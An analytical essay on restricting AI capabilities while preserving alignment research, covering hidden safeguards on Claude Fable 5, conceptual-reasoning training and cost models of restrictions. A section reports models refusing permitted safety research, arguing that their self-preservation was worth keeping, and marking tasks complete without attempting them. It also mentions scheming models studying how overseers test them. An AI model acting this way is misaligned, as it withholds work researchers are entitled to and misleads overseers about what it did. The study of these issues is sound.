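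Researchers could measure how much understanding a model needs to read other models by comparing filtered and unfiltered models like those from Geodesic and Redwood. They would train one of each as an oracle in the same way, then have both read the same set of models with hidden aims. If the filtered oracle found as many secrets but was worse at explaining the motives behind them, a developer could use it to find the secrets and have people explain the motives.

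## Separating alignment research from work that makes AI stronger

Only some alignment researchers need to understand deception, but nearly all who run experiments need to know how to train and modify models. This is also the central skill in AI development. A developer can withhold knowledge of pathogens from a research assistant without making it much less useful, but withholding this skill would remove most of its usefulness.

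### The same code for different ends

Making a model less sycophantic takes nearly the same work as making it better at mathematics. Researchers on either project have to split a training run across several processors and work out why the loss has stopped falling. Their code may differ only in the training examples and the benchmark, so someone reading most of it could not tell which project it was for.

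Scored experiments and interpretability are the parts of alignment research that overlap most with work that makes AI stronger. What interpretability researchers learn about how a network works could also help someone design a better one. A model that is weaker at engineering could still be enough for auditing and conceptual research.

Methods invented for alignment can also make AI stronger, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers, and their choices are used to score the model's answers during training. Alignment researchers helped develop the method because it lets a model learn aims that nobody can write down as a formula. It also turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, such as ChatGPT, which made them far more valuable.

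Greenblatt and Stastny expect this pattern to continue, because a model that doesn't do what people want is less useful as well as less safe. The same training run can therefore make a model both safer and more useful, whatever the researcher intended, so a developer can't identify safety work by asking why somebody is doing it.

### Why Forethought would limit this ability first

Forethought considers the ability to do AI research and development, including chip design, the most worrying of all AI capabilities. Once AI systems can fully automate this work, each generation can speed up the creation of the next. Systems that people can easily control might then give way to superintelligence before governments have time to respond. A small lead over rivals could also become a decisive one, which would concentrate power in very few hands. Automating AI development would also bring forward the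 dangers from many other capabilities, such as pathogen design.

The argument is weaker if progress depends mainly on chip supply and how long experiments take, because faster research labour would then matter less. But even a moderate speed-up would shorten the period in which AI systems are both useful for alignment research and safe to use.

A work-in-progress note from Forethought proposes an international project with a monopoly on certain training runs. The monopoly would cover only runs that use more than a set amount of computation and are meant to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI development or create other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Few companies can afford runs this large, so officials could audit each model during training or place supervisors inside each company.

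A reader of the note asked where the line between permitted and prohibited models would fall. In the note itself, Forethought points out that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. That answer may be good enough for a company selling a medical model, which has no reason to go near the line. An alignment assistant would be close to the line or over it from the start, since agents like Chen and colleagues' already automate some machine-learning research. Under Forethought's rule, a large model trained to do such research well would probably have to come from the international project itself. Forethought also worries that outsiders could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. This would be easier if the permitted and prohibited kinds of work were similar.

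### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried to withhold this ability from the public on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but additional safeguards. The launch post listed three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When a classifier detected one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

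A fourth area appeared only in section 1.5 of the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, and the user would not learn that anything had changed. Anthropic named three ways of weakening an answer:

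- altering the prompt;
- pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction;
- fine-tuning a small number of weights.

It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the card. The first was that it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. The second was that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. That ban mostly restrains companies that intend to obey it, while a technical limit would also apply to companies that don't.

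Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and would let the company release the model sooner. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had guessed at a similar reason. Automated attacks on a classifier work by trying many prompts and noting which ones it blocks, and an attacker learns much less from an answer that is only slightly worse. But the essay also questioned why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic had not used it against cyberattacks, where the need seemed greater.

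### What safety researchers could not find out

Anthropic's stated target was narrower than AI research in general, but safety researchers who train models work close to it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that its author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their own projects would trigger the limits. The uncertain cases included pretraining for safety, later safety training and interpretability. Many of these researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 at all, so the policy could have slowed safety work even where no safeguard triggered.

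The 0.03% estimate is a share of all traffic, so it is a poor measure of the effect on alignment research. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, and 10,000 of those come from safety researchers. The limits would affect 3,000 requests. If safety researchers sent 1,000 of those, a tenth of their requests would get a weakened answer.

Hidden weakening is also worse for research than an open refusal. If an agent writes a slightly worse training program, the experiment may fail, and the researcher may conclude that a good safety method doesn't work. Users also can't report mistakes they can't see, and these reports had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise.

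Other critics doubted Anthropic's motive. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, but he saw the hidden limits as a way to protect its market position. According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

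Howard's objection is serious if the aim is to slow AI development, because Forethought's argument concerns whoever automates the work first, and a limit that applies only to outsiders does not slow the leading company. In its card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and saw no sustained doubling in its rate of progress due to AI. That lowers the immediate risk from Anthropic's own use of the model, but also makes it less clear how much other developers would have gained.

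### What changed when Anthropic made the limits visible

Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. The company apologised, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Section 1.5 of the card, revised on 11 June (Anthropic, 2026), describes classifiers for frontier model development that work like those for the other three areas. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Programmers who connect to the model directly have the request refused and are told why, and they can choose to have it sent to Opus instead.

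Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was still good and that they would have missed the switch without the notice. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Interconnects credited the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust.

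The reversal did more to protect alignment researchers' results than to restore their access to the stronger model. They can now see when they have lost that model, and can rerun the work elsewhere or complain. They may not lose much on simple projects, since Chen and colleagues' agents used Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures. A stronger model might matter more in open-ended research, but the limits kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Fable 5 on such work.

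Like other blocking classifiers, the revised safeguards leave the model's abilities intact. This approach suits a company selling access to the public, but it doesn't help an alignment team inside the company. The team needs its agent to train models, so the classifier would have to distinguish safety experiments from capability experiments that use the same code. Access rules, records of each run and compute limits don't depend on that distinction. For example, a team could let an agent train models of up to two billion parameters and require a person's approval for anything larger.

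### Raising judgement instead of removing engineering

If a developer can't remove a model's engineering skill, it can try to improve the other abilities that alignment research needs. Greenblatt and Stastny would try to improve the three they expect to lag: conceptual work, foresight and strategic judgement.

They expect companies to neglect these abilities because commercial pressure favours tasks with quick, clear feedback. By default, AI systems might specialise in AI development and a few profitable jobs, and become good at safety work only once they were extremely capable. Improving these abilities directly would let developers hand over safety work to a weaker, safer system.

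Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several ways to do it:

- Train on tasks that require difficult judgement but still have a score, such as forecasting, or games in which the player is very unsure how the world works.
- Build tasks close to the wanted ability and pay experts to grade them, even if grading is slow.
- Collect human reasoning in the relevant fields and use extra computation to get as much as possible from it.
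- Test which subjects improve the wanted ability, including unlikely ones, and train more on those.

They accept that some general acceleration of AI progress may be unavoidable, but they are much less keen on making AI systems generally more useful, since that would clearly speed up progress.

Forethought wants to encourage a similar set of abilities, including forecasting, policy analysis and ethical deliberation, which it calls "artificial wisdom". Governments could pay for them through grants, prizes or advance commitments to buy. Forethought wants to help human decision-makers keep up, whereas Greenblatt and Stastny are mainly preparing for AI systems to take over the work.

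A team at Redwood Research is already working to measure and improve conceptual reasoning in AI models, according to its description on the funding site Manifund. The project uses elicitation, which means getting a model to make better use of abilities it already has. One early goal was a critic that writes good objections to an argument. The project grew out of work on how AI systems should reason about cooperating with agents they can't communicate with, but the team also believes it helps safety research more than capabilities research.

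One of its members, Caspar Oesterheld, concedes that many of the skills needed also cause AI risk. *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page from the MATS research training programme, gives coding and some kinds of forecasting as examples. He proposes concentrating on skills that ordinary training doesn't improve, or makes worse by rewarding sycophancy. But Forethought lists forecasting as a helpful ability, and Greenblatt and Stastny suggest it as a training task. So people who broadly agree about the aim disagree about how to classify forecasting.

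### Measuring conceptual reasoning

In August 2026, the team and two Anthropic researchers published a measure of the ability. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Material in the index | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position, for comparison with expert ratings | 1,461 arguments against 560 texts | 60% |
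| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which should be logically consistent | 567 checks approved by the team | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers questions about decisions that involve predictions or copies of the model | 407 questions | 20% |

Random guessing scores 0 on the index. Experts disagree about some of the arguments, so the team estimates that even ideal ratings would score about 85 on LMCA. With perfect scores on the other two benchmarks, the practical ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6.

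Claude Fable 5 leads Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks but not on this one, which suggests that conceptual reasoning can vary partly independently of general ability. The evidence is modest, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 are close in general ability and Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.

Scores have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate in about a year. This weakens the claim that companies will let this ability lag. But a model may learn to judge short arguments long before it can plan a research programme, and the index doesn't yet measure how well models produce arguments. When the index came out, Cooper wrote that the team still planned to publish a proper case for this kind of work.

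### Shared weaknesses and the problem of trust

Critics of this approach reply that the same weaknesses also make AI agents worse at capabilities research. An agent that can't judge an untested idea, or reason well without a clear score, will do both kinds of research poorly, so fixing these weaknesses would speed up both.

Kirgis and colleagues' study supports this, because the agents showed the same weaknesses on the question close to alignment research as on the one in ordinary machine learning. Two papers are too few to establish a rule, but nothing in them suggests that better judgement would have helped only the alignment project.

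Even a favourable result might not satisfy everyone. In the invented example below, conceptual training lets a model do alignment research six months earlier, but it also makes AI development dangerous three months earlier.

| | Without conceptual training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is ready for alignment research | Month 20 | Month 14 |
| AI development skill reaches a dangerous level | Month 24 | Month 21 |
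| Time between the two | 4 months | 7 months |

Someone who plans to hand research over to AI systems gains three months from the training, but someone who is negotiating a pause, or building the technology to verify one, loses three months, because that work needs calendar time and a better AI philosopher may not speed it up. The two could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to do the training.

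The critics also argue that a lack of trustworthiness may hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of skill does. Current models are sometimes sycophantic or dishonest, and humans can't easily check conceptual work. If a model produced a brilliant safety argument, its developers would still have to decide whether to believe it. On this view, conceptual skill will probably improve as models get stronger, but trustworthiness may not, so a research team should work on trustworthiness directly.

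Greenblatt and Stastny agree with part of this. They think that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk would come from scheming. On the default path, they see somewhat more risk from systems that aren't scheming but are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent. That group includes problems of both skill and trust, so their view doesn't settle whether skill or trust is the tighter limit. They also treat most work on scheming as a separate task, and they assume in their case for conceptual training that somebody else succeeds at it.

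If that work fails, better conceptual reasoning could do harm, because a misaligned model might think more clearly about its own aims and about how its overseers test it. The benefit also depends on how the company decides when to stop training. A company that stops at the first model able to do the research can stop earlier, with a weaker and safer model, whereas one that trains until a fixed date will just have a more capable model on that date.

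The case for the training is stronger if models will take over alignment research fully than if they will assist under human supervision. If people check every important conclusion, their time is likely to become the limit, and a model that produces better ideas faster only adds to the work waiting to be checked. The critic that Redwood's team wants to build is a partial exception, because finding mistakes in an argument is part of checking it.

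### Whether philosophy can be trained alone

Philosophy looks like the best candidate for narrow improvement because it matters for questions such as what it means for an AI system to defer to people, and is of little use to an engineer trying to make training cheaper. But a model may get better at philosophy by learning to notice hidden assumptions, weigh weak evidence and drop bad ideas, which would also help the engineer.

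Whether training in one subject improves a model in others may depend as much on the training method as on the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that are good at mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other fields. In a controlled comparison, models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved in other fields, but models fine-tuned on worked solutions generally did not. A developer who wanted to improve a model only at philosophy might therefore fine-tune it on good examples. But a skill that doesn't spread to other subjects may not spread to new philosophical problems either, and alignment researchers mostly need help with new problems.

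Similarity between subjects offers another clue. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) labelled the kinds of reasoning step that models use in each subject and compared their frequencies with a measure called the Jeffreys divergence:

divergence = sum over kinds of step of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the shares of one kind of step in the two subjects, and subjects with identical shares score 0. If 60% of the steps in one subject are calculations and 40% are checks, and the other subject reverses those shares, the divergence is 0.16. Mathematics and coding scored 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks 0.29, and coding and knowledge-intensive tasks 0.69. Nobody appears to have compared philosophical argument and AI development in this way. The comparison would take little effort, and a high divergence would be somewhat encouraging, though two subjects can use different steps and still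 depend on the same judgement.

Greenblatt and Stastny think that by the time AI systems are good enough to take over safety work, training in one area will very likely transfer substantially to others, and they want to use this transfer to find good training tasks. But the same transfer would also let models apply their conceptual skill to AI development. Elicitation doesn't avoid the problem, because elicitation techniques can also spread to other kinds of work. For example, asking models to think step by step began as a simple prompt, and developers later trained models to reason at length on almost everything.

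### An experiment on both abilities

Researchers could test much of this by training a model on conceptual alignment tasks and measuring what happens to its AI development work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a template. It used two open models, with 14 and 12 billion weights, and trained copies by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems and other copies on 40,000 worked solutions. It then tested them on mathematics, coding, knowledge and planning, and general abilities. The new experiment would replace mathematics with alignment arguments:

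1. Make several copies of one model. Train the first to judge and write arguments about alignment, with expert ratings as the reward.
2. Train a second copy on philosophy unrelated to AI, a third on AI development tasks, and a fourth on an equal amount of unrelated text as a control.
3. Repeat the conceptual training by fine-tuning on good examples, to see whether the method changes how far the gains spread.
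4. Test every copy on new alignment arguments and on two kinds of AI development work. One kind has a clear score, such as making a training run faster. The other is open-ended, such as choosing which of ten research ideas to pursue and showing that it works.

The second kind of AI development task is essential, because the two sides make different predictions about it.

| Test after conceptual training | If the skills are separable | If they share a weakness |
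|---|---|---|
| New alignment arguments | Large gain | Large gain |
| AI development with a clear score | Small gain | Small gain |
| Open-ended AI development | Small gain | Large gain |

A team that used only scored tasks could find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the training was safe.

One way to compare gains on different tests is to convert each into months of ordinary progress, using the scores of earlier models. If conceptual training is worth six months on alignment arguments and three on open-ended AI development, the spillover is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, as in the example of the two milestones. A spillover of 1 would mean that the training had only brought ordinary progress forward. The third copy allows the reverse comparison, since practice at AI development might improve alignment research more efficiently than philosophy does.

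Epoch AI reports LMCA results as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', which would be a convenient measure. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 1,445 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model trained on them might learn her taste rather than better judgement. Other experts should therefore write and rate the test. Greenblatt and Stastny also suggest drawing test material from the unpublished work of research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, since a model can't have read it.

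Models of the size used in the template may be too weak for open-ended research. If so, every copy would fail and no one could measure the spillover. A convincing version needs a model near the frontier, and so probably a company willing to run the experiment. The company would also have to decide in advance what to publish, because a method that turned out to improve open-ended AI development would be valuable to every competitor.

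The same models could be used to test whether mistakes come from a lack of skill or a lack of trustworthiness. Researchers would ask each copy alignment questions whose answers they already know, once with neutral wording and once with a hint that the reader hopes for a particular conclusion. If most mistakes appear in both versions, the model lacks skill, and conceptual training addresses the main problem. If the model usually answers well without the hint but poorly with it, more skill would mainly give it better arguments for the wrong conclusion. This test would detect sycophancy, but it would not detect scheming.

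## Estimating how much research the restrictions cost

Restricting a model can slow alignment research in four ways. The model can no longer do some tasks, its safeguards block some harmless requests, and people spend extra time working around both problems. The developer also has to pay for a specially trained model and wait for it. Extra computing power can make up for only some of these losses.

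*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) makes a similar division. An alignment tax is any disadvantage that comes from making a model aligned. The performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned one, the development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready. Leike measures the performance tax by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance, so if a model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.

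Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be too much for a company selling a model, because customers can switch to a competitor. Alignment research could accept a much higher tax. If the alignment work for a new generation of models costs 1% as much as developing that generation, a 1,000% tax raises this to only 11%. He suggested that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable, but that delay would still matter because alignment has to keep up with more capable models.

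This argument works for a model that is merely inefficient. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and somebody can tell which attempt is best. A model that knows nothing about building exploits won't test a sandbox properly however many times it tries, so people or another model have to test it.

### Lost tasks and lost speed

Suppose that a model takes over a share p of a project, measured by the time people would have needed, and does that share s times as fast as they would. Then:

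overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A hypothetical project would take people 100 days. If the model does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people would, it spends 8 days on its share and people spend 20 days on the rest. The project then takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If restrictions cut the model's share to 60%, the model spends 6 days and people spend 40, so the project takes 46 days and the speed-up falls to about 2.2 times.

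A restriction that only slowed the model down would have to cut it from ten times human speed to about three times to reduce the speed-up by the same amount. Making the restricted model faster doesn't help much, because with p at 0.6 even an infinitely fast model gives a speed-up of only 2.5 times.

Extra human work adds a third term, h, to the formula's denominator. If people spend five days checking the full model's work, the project takes 33 days instead of 28, and the speed-up is 3.0.

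The amount of research lost to a restriction therefore depends mainly on how much of the project's work it shifts from models back to people. Removing knowledge of pathogens would hardly change p, while weakening a model's engineering skills would lower p in the area where models currently help most. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5 that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by helping to carry out engineering work, and less by helping with research judgement.

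### What a cap on task length costs

METR estimates time horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. One simple version is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

t is the time a task takes a human expert, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The table uses H = 16 hours, k = 1, and an invented spread of research tasks.

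| Typical task | Share of the project's working hours | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 25% | 29% |

If the model works ten times as fast as people, and people spot each failure at once and do the failed task themselves, the model completes about 69% of the work and the work gets done 2.6 times as fast overall.

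Suppose the developer allows the model only tasks that would take a person two hours or less. People can do longer tasks themselves or split some of them into two-hour pieces. Splitting takes human time, because somebody has to write a brief for each piece, read the result and fit it to the others. Splitting can also help the full model, which is more reliable on short pieces, so in a fair comparison its team can split tasks too, wherever this saves time. The figures below assume that half of the longer work can be split.

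| Arrangement | Time for a 1,000-hour project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 20 minutes of joining per piece | 329 hours | 3.0 |
| Capped model, 20 minutes of joining per piece | 451 hours | 2.2 |
| Capped model, one hour of joining per piece | 543 hours | 1.8 |
| Capped model, no splitting | 625 hours | 1.6 |

A developer can keep the cap and recover some of the lost research by joining the split pieces of work faster. The loss from work that can't be split is harder to reduce.

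The research speed lost to the cap also grows as models improve. If H rises tenfold to 160 hours, the full model's speed-up roughly doubles to 6.2, while the capped model's rises only from 2.2 to 2.5. A team that accepts the cap this year might find it hard to justify two years later.

These figures probably make both models look better than they are. METR's tasks mostly have clear answers, whereas much alignment research does not, so H could be far shorter for research. People also don't spot every failure immediately. In the divided sycophancy study, each piece of work looked acceptable but the conclusion was wrong.

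### Harmless requests that classifiers block

The clearest published comparison of blocking rates comes from FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks that include computational biology, formal proofs and speeding up programs on graphics processors. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports the share of calls to each model that its classifiers blocked. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked calls instead.

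| Model | Calls blocked | Attempts affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not given | Not given | 18.7% |

42% of Fable 5's calls were blocked, all of them within 26% of the attempts, so the affected attempts must have involved more calls than average. Either longer tasks are more likely to trigger a classifier, or switching to a weaker model makes a task take longer, and both would be bad for a research agent.

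The scores allow a rough estimate of how much blocking lowered Fable 5's result. If the affected attempts did only as well as Opus 4.8 does on average, Fable 5 must have scored about 39% on the others, and blocking lowered its overall score by about 5 points. If every affected attempt failed, it must have scored about 45.5% on the others, and blocking could have lowered its overall score by as much as 12 points. Both estimates are uncertain because the affected tasks may have been unusually hard or easy.

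Fairly small differences in policy may explain much of the gap between the two models. Opus 5's classifiers let it look for flaws in source code, and Fable 5 has broader biological safeguards. Anthropic doesn't break the blocked calls down by subject, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more.

Blocks were far less common in ordinary use. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that it had tuned them conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. As with the limits on AI development, an average over all users probably understates the effect on alignment researchers.

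The company Mercor tested Fable 5 on its own software-engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, in June and again after Anthropic re-released the model with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Fable 5's score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, which cut its lead over Opus 4.8 (45.3%) by about half. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier flagging more harmless coding and debugging requests. Scores on professional tasks outside software hardly changed.

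A block hinders research less when the replacement model is good. Anthropic now sends Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which is much stronger than Opus 4.8 at most work. In the formula, a good replacement lowers s for the blocked tasks, whereas an outright refusal lowers p.

Blocking rates also go out of date quickly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that any score measured with classifiers running can change, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. The company has since moved in both directions. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but it gave Claude Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin while it works on reducing false positives. A team that budgets for blocked requests should measure the rate on its own work and again after every update.

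### Models that refuse safety research

Some models decline alignment work even without a classifier. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help.

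The purpose of the research affected refusals most. The two models refused far more often when the research aimed to reduce self-preservation or change a model's values than when it aimed to improve mathematics. They sometimes objected that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping, or that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less.

Souly and colleagues also encountered refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to reformat text describing their test scenarios because doing so would assist research on deception. In another project, it helped only after a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the document.

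A researcher loses a few minutes to an open refusal but can lose more to a hidden one. When working without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview often marked a task as complete without attempting it, though they sometimes did the work after two or three automatic reminders. A team running hundreds of agents would have to check for this.

Later models did not refuse outright in similar tests. According to AISI's results in Anthropic's card, Opus 5 partly refused 11.1% of safety research tasks, compared with 18.1% for Opus 4.7, 9.4% for Opus 4.8 and 7.2% for Mythos 5. AISI's earlier scenarios deliberately included topics that had provoked odd behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a typical researcher would see.

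Explaining that a request is for safety research may not reduce refusals. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a small test of four older models on 100 harmless rewriting tasks, in which some of the models refused more often when the request included this explanation.

These refusals belong in the baseline because capability shaping doesn't cause them, and an unrestricted model also fails to do some of the research it is capable of. A team that compared a restricted model with a perfectly cooperative one would overstate how much the restrictions reduce research.

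### How much models speed up research now

To use the formula, a developer needs realistic values for p and s, and the best current evidence doesn't provide them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, based partly on benchmark scores. Those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

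The formula shows how both figures could be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at about half of the work and did nothing for the other half, the overall speed-up would be about 1.9. This is only an illustration, because progress on benchmarks also depends on computing power and is not the same as research output. According to Infobae, METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

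The estimate of 1.9 is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A biology exercise gives larger speed-ups for particular projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes graders' estimates that the reports teams wrote with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken people 15 working days to reproduce without it, and that reports written with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 days. If the teams spent the 16 hours that participants mentioned, and a working day is eight hours, the speed-ups are about 7.5 times and 4.2 times. Switching from the stronger model to the weaker one would then lose nearly half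 of the speed-up.

However, no report in the exercise has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Producing plans seven times as fast has little value if the plans are unworkable, so a study of restrictions has to measure research quality as well as speed.

### An experiment on the same projects

No published study appears to have given the same alignment projects to a full model and a restricted one. The comparisons on FrontierBench and APEX-SWE cover a single kind of restriction, and neither benchmark tests alignment research. A more useful experiment could work as follows:

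1. Choose unpublished alignment questions that cover scored experiments, interpretability, auditing and conceptual work.
2. Randomly assign each question to several small teams of similar experience. One team uses the full model, one uses the restricted model, and one works without AI. All have the same budget for experiments.
3. Record working hours directly instead of asking people how much time they saved. Label every delay as a lost task, a blocked request, a refusal, or time spent checking and joining.
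4. Ask outside experts to review the results without telling them which model a team used. A project counts as finished when it reaches an agreed standard.
5. Repeat the experiment with each restriction separately, such as missing cyber knowledge or a two-hour cap, and then with all of them together.

The team without AI provides the baseline for calculating the overall speed-ups, and the other teams' records supply p, s and h. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers knew that AI systems had written the papers, which may have affected their scores. Here every paper would have human authors, so it would be easier to hide from reviewers which model, if any, a team had used.

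The projects should last for days, because short tests can miss large differences. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did about equally well on Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic also gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, but one run with an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 after abandoning part of the goal, and another delivered nothing because the model kept checking its work. Three runs are too few to measure the gap, but they show how a restriction that barely affects benchmark scores could still ruin a long project.

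The less a restriction slows research, the more projects researchers need to detect the slowdown. Suppose that completion times for similar projects typically differ by a factor of about 1.65. Researchers would need about 16 projects with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 3.6-fold and a 2.2-fold speed-up. They would need nearly 120 with each model to have the same chance of detecting a restriction that made projects take 20% longer. A small study could therefore rule out a severe slowdown, but it could not show that a restriction barely slows research.

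### When a slower system is still worth having

A restricted model can produce more research in total if developers can use it for longer. Suppose the full model speeds up research by a factor of 3.6 but becomes too dangerous to run after four months, while the restricted model speeds it up by a factor of 2.2. People can keep working without AI after the full model is shut down, so the comparison should count only the research that each model adds. In four months, the full model adds about 10.4 months of ordinary human progress. The restricted model adds about 1.2 months of progress for each month of use, so it has to remain safe for nearly nine months to add as much.

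That condition is hard to meet if the restrictions delay the danger only slightly. It is easier to meet if the full model would be safe for only a few weeks, or if the restrictions hardly lower p. Removing weapons knowledge would probably meet it even if doing so added very little time.

Starting earlier can offset some of the research lost to the restrictions. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes between a system's performance, its cost and the date it becomes available. If a company needs six months to build safeguards strong enough for the full model, but can safely use a restricted one immediately, it can do six months of research with the restricted model in the meantime. That research may also help to build the safeguards.

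The type of restriction affects whether this head start exists. A company can quickly add a cap on task length or a blocking classifier to a finished model. Filtering the training data adds little to the cost of pretraining, but a model filtered specially for alignment research needs its own pretraining run, and may be finished after the general model it was supposed to precede. A company could avoid this delay by filtering weapons material from all its models.

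Running more copies speeds up only the model's share of the work. With p at 0.6, using more copies to raise s from 10 to 100 increases the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5, because people still have to do the other 40%. With p at 0.95, the same change increases it from 6.9 to 16.8. Extra copies are therefore most useful for scored experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, which need little human help.

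A team can also use both models. Suppose the restricted model does 60% of the 100-day project at ten times human speed, the full model does another 20% under such close supervision that it is only twice as fast as people, and people do the rest. The project then takes 36 days, compared with 46 for the restricted model alone and 28 for the unrestricted one. Using the full model for only a fifth of the work therefore recovers more than half of the lost time.
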